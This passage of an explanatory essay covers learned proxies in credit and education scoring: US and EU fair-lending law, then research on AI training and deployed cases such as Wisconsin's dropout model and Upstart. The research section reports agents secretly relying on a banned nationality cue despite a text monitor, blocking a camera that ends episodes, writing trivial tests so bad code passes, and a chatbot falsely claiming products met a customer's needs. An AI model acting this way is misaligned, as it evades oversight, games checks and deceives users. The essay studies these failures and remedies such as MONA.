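Even a lender that openly rewards good schools could avoid liability, because the intention has to concern the protected group, not just school quality. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the old test as a tool for weeding out "unintended bias", and bias from a learned proxy is usually unintended.

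In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act. Other discrimination laws forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" people, and the Supreme Court has read such phrases as covering effects. The credit Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. The agency also worries that lenders afraid of the effects test will start taking race into account. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some opponents pointed out that the Act tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would be strange if every violation had to be intentional. Others said the test matters most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove.

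The phrase about intention has an earlier source, a July 2025 memorandum quoted by Hellman. In it, the US Attorney General used nearly the same words to warn universities and others against adopting neutral criteria, such as geographic targeting, to favour particular groups. The credit rule also includes the word "advantaging", so a lender that dropped N specifically to approve more Black applicants might wonder whether it was now acting with intention. A lender that had never looked at N would not face that question. Greenberg Traurig notes, however, that the CFPB still permits special credit programmes aimed at particular places or income levels if they don't use protected traits directly.

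Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Individual borrowers can also argue in their own cases that the Act covers effects, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

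### Laws that don't depend on intention

The invented lender makes home loans, so it can't rely on Regulation B alone. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers unintended effects. The US housing department set out a procedure for such claims in 2013 and proposed in January 2026 to withdraw it (HUD, 2026). In *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, Lehman (2026) points out that courts would then decide these cases without the department's regulations. The claims would survive because they are based on the statute. If the same lender used N for car loans, the Fair Housing Act generally wouldn't help a rejected applicant, and the outcome of a federal case could depend on how N got its weight.

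State law may fill some of that gap. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026. According to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the association says the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported on September 4.

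European law instead distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and a business can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral criterion that puts a group at a disadvantage, and a business can justify that if the criterion is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that an algorithm can discriminate directly even if nobody intends it to. For example, a British case from 1990 involved a council that let people of pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the criterion itself separated men from women.

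This argument works best for inputs that are practically inseparable from a protected trait, as pension age was. N isn't, since people of every ethnic group live near poor schools. A European court would be more likely to treat the use of N as possible indirect discrimination and ask whether the lender really needed it. Neither approach requires proof that anyone meant to harm a group.

### What if the lender finds the proxy and keeps it?

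Suppose that in the third year a reviewer discovers N's weight and finds that it lowers Black applicants' scores. If the lender keeps using the model unchanged, has it now "applied" N with the intention of disadvantaging them?

Arguably it has. The commentary covers criteria "designed *or* applied" with the forbidden intention, so an innocent design isn't a complete defence. Each new decision applies the model again, and at each annual review somebody approves it knowing what it does. *Feeney* refers to a course of action that a legislature "selected or reaffirmed", so keeping a rule can be as intentional as adopting it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2015, when it considered a Bulgarian company that had put electricity meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district. It said this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced *or maintained* the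 practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin.

But the lender's reason for keeping N still matters under all of these tests. *Feeney* requires more than awareness of the consequences, and a lender that keeps N because N predicts well is acting in spite of the harm. If US courts read the commentary the same way, discovering the proxy and leaving it in place wouldn't be enough on its own. The two lawsuits are about whether the CFPB could make the rule, so they may not settle this point.

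Discovery would still change the evidence. One commenter told the CFPB that parts of an effects claim could help to prove intentional discrimination, and an obvious candidate for such evidence is how much accuracy a model loses without N. In the earlier example where schools do affect finances, a lender with a one-year label could delete N and lose almost no accuracy. If it refused, a court might reasonably ask what other reason it had for keeping N. A lender with a ten-year label would lose more than half of its model's predictive power by deleting N, so it could say that it kept N for accuracy. The long horizon therefore makes an innocent explanation easier to believe, whether or not it is true.

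A test of intention also gives lenders a reason not to check their models for discriminatory effects. Under the effects test, a lender that never checked its model could still lose a case. Under the new commentary, a report showing that N harms Black applicants is mainly a risk to the lender that commissioned it. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. Many will have to do so anyway, because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply to them.

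## What have controlled experiments shown?

In an experiment, researchers can build both the intended criterion and a proxy into the data, then see which one the trained system uses. A lender that audits its own model, by contrast, doesn't know which decisions would have been right.

### A loan agent with a planted proxy

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the experiment closest to the invented lender. In *MONA*, they generated loan applications by computer, each listing the applicant's age, income, expenses, gender, education, occupation and nationality. They first set the correct decision to "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" English. Comparing income with expenses therefore gave the correct decision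 70% of the time, while nationality gave it 100% of the time.

The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized the relevant facts of each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the summary. It gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a second language model read each summary and deducted up to 1 point for mentioning nationality. An agent that relied on cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

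Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains both steps on the total reward, produced agents that scored higher than that. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, so the correct decision stayed the same. The agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality was affecting their decisions. The text monitor hadn't prevented this, even though the summaries incurred almost no penalty. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one run, so that references to nationality earned points, the results were much the same.

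In the prompts printed in the paper, the researchers ask the agent for the most relevant factors and never tell it to ignore nationality, so the monitor's penalty was the only sign that it shouldn't use nationality. An explicit instruction might not have prevented this either. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) reports that language models used information they had been told not to use, which the researchers detected by removing the information and checking whether the answer changed.

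Nationality was also an unrealistically good proxy, because the researchers copied it from the correct decision. If it had matched that decision only 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of cash flow, using it would not have raised the agent's best possible score above 0.4. The lender's formula is more sensitive to weak proxies because it predicts a number, so even a slight link between N and the outcome can lower its error.

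### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent's action at step t to maximise the expected value of

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises

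r_I(t) + r_A(t)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action led to.

In the loan experiment, both methods used the same rewards. In ordinary training, each summary was evaluated on the monitor's deduction plus the points from the decision that followed, while in MONA it was evaluated on the deduction alone. MONA therefore gave agents no incentive to write summaries that helped the later decision match the biased data. Its agents scored about 0.4, the most they could get without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to their scores.

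Farquhar and colleagues explain the result with the control incentives described earlier. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent only has an incentive to control the current step, though this still includes an incentive to influence the overseer. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert on the original reward if the forecast matches the rewards that the expert would go on to earn.

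MONA wouldn't help with the lender's scoring formula. The formula makes one decision from a file that includes N, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step. MONA is more relevant to the steering agent, which earns its reward ten years later. Under MONA, the lender would reward each piece of advice according to an overseer's forecast of whether the move would help. The lender wouldn't have to wait ten years, but how well the agent learned would depend on the forecast.

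#### When the forecast comes from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a forecast that sounds more objective. They had a fixed language model decide on the loan after reading each summary, and used the points from that decision as the summary's approval. The agent again depended on nationality, even though they still trained it one step at a time.

They describe a range of possible forecasts. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help with a plan that the overseer could carry out personally. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Its traders might notice that nationality predicts the recorded decision and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the use of nationality without knowing it.

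This is a serious problem for the lender. It could forecast someone's finances in ten years by fitting a model to old records, but rewarding the steering agent with that model's score can teach it to recommend moves that don't help, as the earlier example showed. The lender could base the forecast on somebody's judgement instead, but people can believe in proxies too. An experienced adviser might well approve of every move to a better school district, whether or not it helped.

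### Longer horizons in a gridworld

The loan agent took only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler task to study longer horizons. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers didn't want this, so their ideal reward, which the agent never receives, deducts a point for the second box.

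The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of future steps that training took into account. With an accurate forecast, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, this behavior began at longer horizons. However, when the researchers added errors to the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

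Unwanted behaviour doesn't always increase with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Still, the gridworld is the most direct evidence in this section that a longer training horizon can favour an unintended strategy, all else being equal. But the gridworld exploit takes several moves to set up, whereas a longer label increases the weight on N without any planning.

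*SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking by coding agents, found a similar pattern with task size. The largest measured gap from reward hacking was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Larger programs give an agent more places to go wrong, so the larger gap may have little to do with how late the reward arrives.

#### Costs and replication

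By design, a MONA agent earns less of the reward that the developers measure. It can miss good strategies as well as bad ones, because it learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They also built an auction task in which they expected ordinary agents to collude and MONA agents not to, but neither kind settled into collusion.

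An agent can earn less measured reward and still do better work. In a programming task, agents wrote their own tests and then wrote code to pass them. Agents with ordinary training wrote trivial tests and bad code that passed them. Agents trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the gridworld result against the original team's released data. Ordinary agents exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases. MONA agents never did, and they behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one learned from examples. The best resulting agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that it may have been too incompetent to exploit the camera. The training runs lasted at most 3,072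 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did not repeat the loan experiment.

### Later outcomes can also remove a proxy

Other experiments support waiting for outcomes before rating a model's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on what to buy. When training rewarded the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed when neither did. When the evaluator instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, the value of the purchases rose during training and ended above zero.

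Farquhar and colleagues respond that this kind of hindsight addresses one-step failures but can encourage multi-step strategies, as their outcome-based forecast did. The two results are also compatible because their later outcomes differed in kind. The simulated customers' later outcome was what they wanted, a product that met their needs, while the loan agent's was a decision record that the researchers had deliberately biased. Waiting helps if the final label is closer to the intended criterion than the early one. The lender's ten-year label, financial position, may be further from ability to repay than a record of missed payments is.

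*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward in a task with a known best strategy. The agent must identify a hidden item, and it can pay for tools that give imperfect clues before answering. The outcome reward depends only on the final answer and how much the agent spent. The process reward scores each clue as it arrives, based on whether it clarifies the answer enough to justify its cost.

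The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on each reward. They then compared the agents' choices with those of several known rules in situations where the rules lead to different choices. Agents trained on outcomes were closest to the best strategy, which is based on the value of whole sequences of clues. Those trained on one-step process rewards were closest to a rule based only on the value of the next clue. An agent following that rule can stop too early when no single clue is worth buying but two together would be.

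Wu and colleagues also varied γ, the share of later progress that counts towards the current choice. At 0, the ideal behaviour under the process reward matched the one-step rule, and at 1 it matched the best strategy. The agents' choices shifted from being closer to the one-step rule to being closer to the best strategy when γ was between 0.5 and 0.7. In the test situations, the ideal behaviours under the process and outcome rewards stopped conflicting when γ was between 0.90 and 0.95. The main contrast between outcome and one-step rewards also held for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English.

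In this task, the short-sighted reward produced the wrong rule, and the long-sighted outcome reward produced the right one. But the outcome reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted, and the task contained no planted proxy, so the experiment did not test what a model learns from a flawed outcome label. The process scores also came from a formula the researchers wrote by hand, and Wu and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended tasks.

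### Proxies that match the goal throughout training

Training in the loan experiment rewarded the use of nationality, whereas in goal misgeneralization a model learns the wrong goal even though training rewards the intended one. The early experiments, by Langosco and colleagues, used video games. As *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, agents trained on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the end. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent this.

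Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a training method that works when such levels are rarer. Their measure is regret, the difference between the best score possible in a given maze and the score that the agent gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

Suppose the corner-seeking mouse from earlier scores 1 in the 99% of mazes where the cheese is in the corner and 0 in the rest. Its average regret is only 0.01, but its regret is 1 in each maze where it fails. They propose minimax regret, which trains the mouse against an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. The adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

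They prove that this works if training is good enough. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training gets within a small amount ε of that ideal, regret is at most ε in every maze, and so also on average over any mixture of mazes the mouse later meets. If the mouse can't see everything, the guarantee must allow for regret that no mouse could avoid.

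The researchers tested the idea in three gridworlds, varying the share of training levels in which the goal and the proxy differed. With ordinary training, agents reliably pursued the real goal only when that share reached about 10% in two gridworlds and 1% in the third. Training with the most advanced adversary succeeded in all three at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%, but only when the researchers gave the adversary the exact regret. In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret, for example by comparing the agent's latest score with its best earlier score on the same level. In a task with keys and chests, where good scores were rare, these estimates were so misleading that ordinary training did better.

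The method also assumes that once developers find the unusual situations, they can train in them with a reliable reward for the true goal. A lender can't do this with people. It would need applicants for whom N and family wealth are no longer correlated, such as those from a poor district that has just got good schools. If its records contain no such applicants, it would have to make new loans and wait ten years for the results. The file also leaves out family wealth, so some regret would remain however good the training was.

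#### Which proxy, and for how long

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects to see which goal they had learned. The training was consistent with a preference for red things, for crosses or for both. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of network. The network's design therefore partly determined which of two equally good proxies the agents learned, and nobody had specified that choice.

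They also trained some agents on a second object after the first. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second object didn't have. This would matter to a lender that discovered a proxy and tried to remove it with further training, but not to one that refits a simple formula from scratch. Further training can sometimes remove learned behavior, though. Farquhar and colleagues started one gridworld agent with the camera exploit already learned, and MONA training removed it.

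#### A cue that costs nothing to follow

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a proxy in the training of a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question and rewarded only correct final answers. They then put the tag on maths problems. The table shows how often agents searched the web on one set of school-level problems.

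| Training | Problems with the tag | Same problems without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Factual questions had no tag | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Factual questions had the tag | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| As above, with a penalty for needless tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The agent in the third row answered 83.0% of problems correctly with the tag and 84.4% without it. Someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the difference, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues removed the habit by having another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting 0.5 points if it wasn't.

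The effect depended on the tool and on the tag's meaning. Adding tags that suggested programming to the maths problems caused little needless use of Python. During training, the agent had got much better at the factual questions but hardly any better at maths, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. Adding programming tags to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

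More detailed feedback helps only if it contains the right information. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in small text-based worlds where the visible reward differed from a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward but not the hidden score, and giving the models more precise credit for individual actions didn't solve this. Yang and colleagues' penalty presumably worked because it added a judgement about which searches were needed, whereas more precise credit only divides the same faulty reward more exactly among the actions.

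### From a few steps to ten years

The loan agent finished in two steps, and the camera task lasted at most 50 steps. A simulator can run ten years in seconds, and a training algorithm has no information about how long the researchers waited for a reward. A real decade differs because the world changes while no new outcomes arrive to correct the model's weights. The planted-proxy experiments kept the link between proxy and reward fixed during training and broke it only in a test. They therefore show that training can make a model depend on a proxy, but they don't measure how long it would take anyone to notice that the proxy had stopped working.

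The researchers also chose how strong each proxy was and knew which input to change in the test. A real lender might have thousands of inputs and no reason to suspect any one of them. In the synthetic loan data, nationality had no link with education, occupation or income level, so changing it still left an ordinary application. Real inputs are correlated, and changing one while keeping the rest can produce an application that would rarely occur. These experiments can't show how common learned proxies are among real lenders, because the researchers put the proxies in themselves.

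Researchers could test this more directly by simulating people whose finances and neighbourhoods change every year, training the same system on outcomes after one, two, five and ten years, and comparing how much each version relies on neighbourhood. They could include several overlapping inputs of ordinary strength, so that they wouldn't know in advance which one training would favour. None of these studies varied the delay in this way.

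## What do deployed systems show?

For about a decade, Wisconsin used a decision model whose outcome label took years to arrive. The Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored middle school pupils on how likely they were to finish high school on time, so that schools could give extra help to those most at risk. It resembles the invented lender's model in several ways: the state retrained it every year, its training data were always several years old, and its inputs included facts about each pupil's school. Unlike the lender, which refuses applicants with bad scores, Wisconsin meant a bad score to bring help.

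### Wisconsin's dropout model

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the system using data and models from the state's education department. Each model had more than 40 inputs. Most were facts about the pupil, such as attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender and whether the family was poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches. Others described the pupil's year group, including its size, average test scores and share of non-White pupils. The label was whether the pupil graduated within four years of entering high school.

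The department trained a new model for each grade every year, on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020-21 learned from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011-12 and 2015-16, so even its newest examples were five years old. If a school improved sharply in autumn 2020, its first eighth-graders after the change would graduate in 2025 and could first enter the training data for the 2025-26 model. The 2029-30 model would be the first trained only on year groups from after the change.

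A pupil counted as high risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of error, was below 78.5%. About 11% of pupils were in this group, and the department advised schools to attend to them first. Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders against their later graduation outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils had graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

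This finding differs less than they suggest from studies that found life outcomes hard to predict. Their own model, trained on the DEWS inputs, had an R² of 0.18, and the best teams in the Fragile Families Challenge reached about 0.2 for school grades. A model can sort pupils into useful broad groups while explaining little of the variation in who graduates.

It's less clear whether the labels helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below the high-risk cut-off with pupils just above it, who were nearly identical except for the label. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, from −2 to 12 points, is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

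If DEWS labels helped some pupils graduate, they would also affect training, because later models would predict lower risk for similar pupils. Perdomo and colleagues tested for such an effect by adding past DEWS scores to a model that already had the other inputs, and its predictions hardly changed. But those inputs almost completely determined the scores, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

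### How much of the prediction came from schools?

To find out whether individual scores were worth having, Perdomo and colleagues trained two more models on data from about 160,000 pupils and tested them on about 40,000 others. One used all the DEWS inputs plus census and school-finance figures for each district. The other used only school and district data, so it gave classmates identical scores.

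| Group of pupils | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the state | About 90% |
| Riskiest 11% according to school and district facts alone | 68% |
| Riskiest 11% according to all the inputs | 61% |

Data on where pupils went to school was enough to identify a group whose graduation rate was 22 percentage points below average. Adding all the recorded data about the pupils themselves identified a group whose rate was another 7 points lower. By that measure, information about the pupils' environment accounted for about three quarters of the model's ability to identify those at risk.

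This way of counting favours the environment, though, because school and district facts are added first and get credit for any information they share with facts about pupils. The two overlap because Wisconsin's districts are segregated by income and race. For example, school and district facts alone could predict which pupils qualified for free or cheaper lunches with an error rate of 28%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Perdomo and colleagues didn't train a model on the personal facts alone. Such a model might also have found a group with a graduation rate between 60% and 70%, and then the personal facts would have seemed to provide most of the predictive information.

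They describe the gain from personal facts as slight, which is fair for their purpose because extra help that adds 5 points would produce about as many new graduates in either group. But the gain in prediction isn't so slight, since personal facts raised the AUC by 0.08, compared with 0.002 from adding race and gender in the loan audit by Coots and colleagues.

The comparison also measures what Tschantz calls capacity, while the question about learned proxies is whether the model used the school facts. Those facts could predict graduation well by themselves, but a model with all the inputs might have got the same information from attendance and test scores. Perdomo and colleagues did find that their full model gave most pupils at the same school nearly the same chance of graduating. That fits a model that relies on school facts, but most pupils in the state had a predicted chance between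 90% and 100%, so scores within an ordinary school would have been close together anyway.

The study also doesn't compare outcome horizons. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that officials could forecast graduation from the time children start school, because school and district facts change so little. This agrees with the lender's yearly rule, under which present finances go out of date while the neighbourhood keeps having an effect. But they tested only eighth-graders, although the state had a separate model for each grade from fifth to eighth. These models all predicted the same outcome, so their horizons ranged from roughly five to eight years. If school facts had more weight in the fifth-grade model than in the eighth-grade one, that would be some evidence that longer horizons favour school facts, although the difference could also arise because pupils' own records become more informative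 with age.

### What officials chose, and what they knew

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction deliberately gave the model each pupil's school and demographic traits, but left the weights to training. On its page about the *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department explains that it used these traits so that the model would compare each pupil with the most similar pupils possible.

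Many people in the schools didn't know that race, gender and lunch status were inputs. The department's guide for schools didn't mention it, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. Educators told the news site that they had received little training on how the system produced its predictions. Middle schools in Racine had once used the scores to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom, so a bad score didn't always lead to the kind of help the designers intended.

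The Markup also reported that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. That measure is harsh because a high-risk label meant an estimated chance of graduating on time below 78.5%, so many pupils with the label would do so even if every estimate were perfect. The site reported, from an early version of the research by Perdomo and colleagues, that the labels had no effect on graduation, but the published interval is too wide to support that.

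The findings about race are harder to dismiss. The Markup found that the predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite problem. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils scored closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

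Both findings can be true. If a smaller share of a group graduates, more of its members will get high-risk labels, including more who go on to graduate, even if the model underrates the group's risk compared with other groups. The model also used race as an input, which in theory allows a model to correct errors of this kind. But Ashurst and colleagues proved their guarantee for optimal predictors, and Wisconsin's model evidently wasn't optimal.

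The Markup's reporters examined the department's unpublished research and concluded that the department had known since 2021 that the predictions weren't fair. If so, officials tolerated the result from 2021 on, whatever they had expected at the start. A spokesperson told the site that the model was "math that reflects our systems" and that the education system itself was systemically racist. That's a plausible description of how the weights arose, but it doesn't explain why the department kept using them.

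The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, after the investigation. In a letter to school districts, it said it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils, but did not mention race or accuracy.

Mia Townsend, a pupil The Markup had interviewed, later wrote that officials should use such algorithms to work out how to improve schools like those she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues similarly propose directing help to struggling schools openly. The school would then be a criterion that somebody had chosen and could defend. Struggling pupils at good schools would lose out, however. The full model gave about 10% of the pupils in the test less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the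 model with only school and district facts didn't flag them.

### A school variable that training picked

Lenders have also used information about schools, and their labels arrive sooner than Wisconsin's. Upstart, whose lending model uses more than 1,500 variables, asks applicants which college they attended. In 2020 a group of Democratic senators asked the company how this affected its decisions, and the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations* reprints Upstart's answers.

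Upstart's staff looked up facts about each college, such as its students' average admission-test score, and gave these to the training algorithm without the college's name. According to the company, training kept the variables that improved predictions of default and set the boundaries between groups of colleges, with no cut-offs specified by hand. The database also contained graduation rates and graduates' average incomes, which the model might have used in future, but the test-score data were more complete. So people supplied the candidate variables and training selected among them, and the selection may have depended partly on how complete the data were for each variable.

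Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes an outside test of the effect by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. The group requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree, changing the college but keeping details such as income and savings the same. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

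This was a counterfactual test, but it was not perfectly controlled. The group made 26 requests over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. Upstart replied that both the report and the model had changed during that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. The group disputes this. Even if Upstart is right, the college is the obvious explanation for the rest.

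The company also argued that test scores were less closely related to race than ordinary credit scores were. By its estimates, Black applicants made up 18% of applicants from colleges in the lowest test-score band and 11% of those from colleges in the highest. For FICO credit scores, the figures were 25% and 8%. This comparison is a reasonable answer to the charge that the variable was a proxy for race, but it doesn't show what the variable was a proxy for, which might have been future earnings, family wealth or something else.

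Later in 2020, after talks with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model would treat the college as 10% above average overall.

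From then on, the model used a variable about each college that people had chosen and whose values they had rewritten, though training still determined its weight. Someone who saw only the loan decisions could not have known that the variable's origin had changed.

#### What the monitor could and couldn't find

As part of the same talks, the three organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test the model independently. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm found no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates, by a margin it considered significant in practice.

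The monitor defined a close proxy as a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because of its link with a protected trait. Upstart uses a similar definition in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. It measures how well a variable predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, and then within a single demographic group. If most of the predictive power disappears, the variable may be a proxy. Upstart runs this test separately from model-building so that it can also catch variables that a model isn't using yet but might learn to use.

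The lender's N could pass such a test, like the zip codes in Hellman's bank example, and still be a learned proxy for family wealth. The monitor's result therefore provides evidence about one kind of proxy but little about the kind in the lender's model.

The monitor's method, like Sharma's test, examined inputs one at a time. Relman Colfax acknowledges that the method could therefore miss a proxy that a complex model forms internally by combining several inputs.

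The monitor believed it had found a viable alternative model with smaller disparities for Black applicants. It thought Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model if its accuracy fell within the margin of error of the current model's estimated accuracy. Upstart argued that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate, and the two never settled the disagreement. Both knew about the disparities by then, so keeping the current model meant tolerating them.

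### A school variable that people picked

In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over another such variable, the Cohort Default Rate. This is a US government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. Earnest denies the allegations. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presents the case as one about the use of AI.

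The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement in this case, shows that people chose the proxy, although it can look like a learned one. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans, which used a college's default rate until September 2017, was a "scorecard" whose variables *and weights* people had selected based on what they thought would predict default. They had reason to expect trouble, because a federal regulator had taken action against Sallie Mae Bank over the same variable in 2014, a year before Earnest launched the product.

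Earnest's model for the new student loans it launched in 2019 comes closer to learning. The state alleged that Earnest designed it at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018 underwriters could overrule the refinancing model, and they might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. A model that learns to copy such decisions will pick up whatever preferences produced them, as happened with the model that marked down statistics degrees because CV reviewers were biased. Training could then reproduce in the second model a weight that somebody chose for the first. The settlement doesn't establish how far this happened. Such a model would also be learning from earlier decisions rather than outcomes, so the length of the outcome horizon wouldn't matter.

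Rejected applicants would have struggled to discover any of this. When Earnest's staff turned someone down, they picked the official reasons from a menu, and some versions of the menu left out education variables. If the real reason wasn't listed, they picked a different reason.

Under the settlement, Earnest can't use the default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. As with deleting N, other inputs may carry some of the same information. Earnest must also test its models every year for discriminatory effects, keep an inventory of each model's training data and parameters, and store every applicant's inputs alongside any later defaults. The record-keeping terms may be more useful than the ban, because somebody investigating a future model could check whether a variable got its weight from a person or from training.

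### A formula with the school written in

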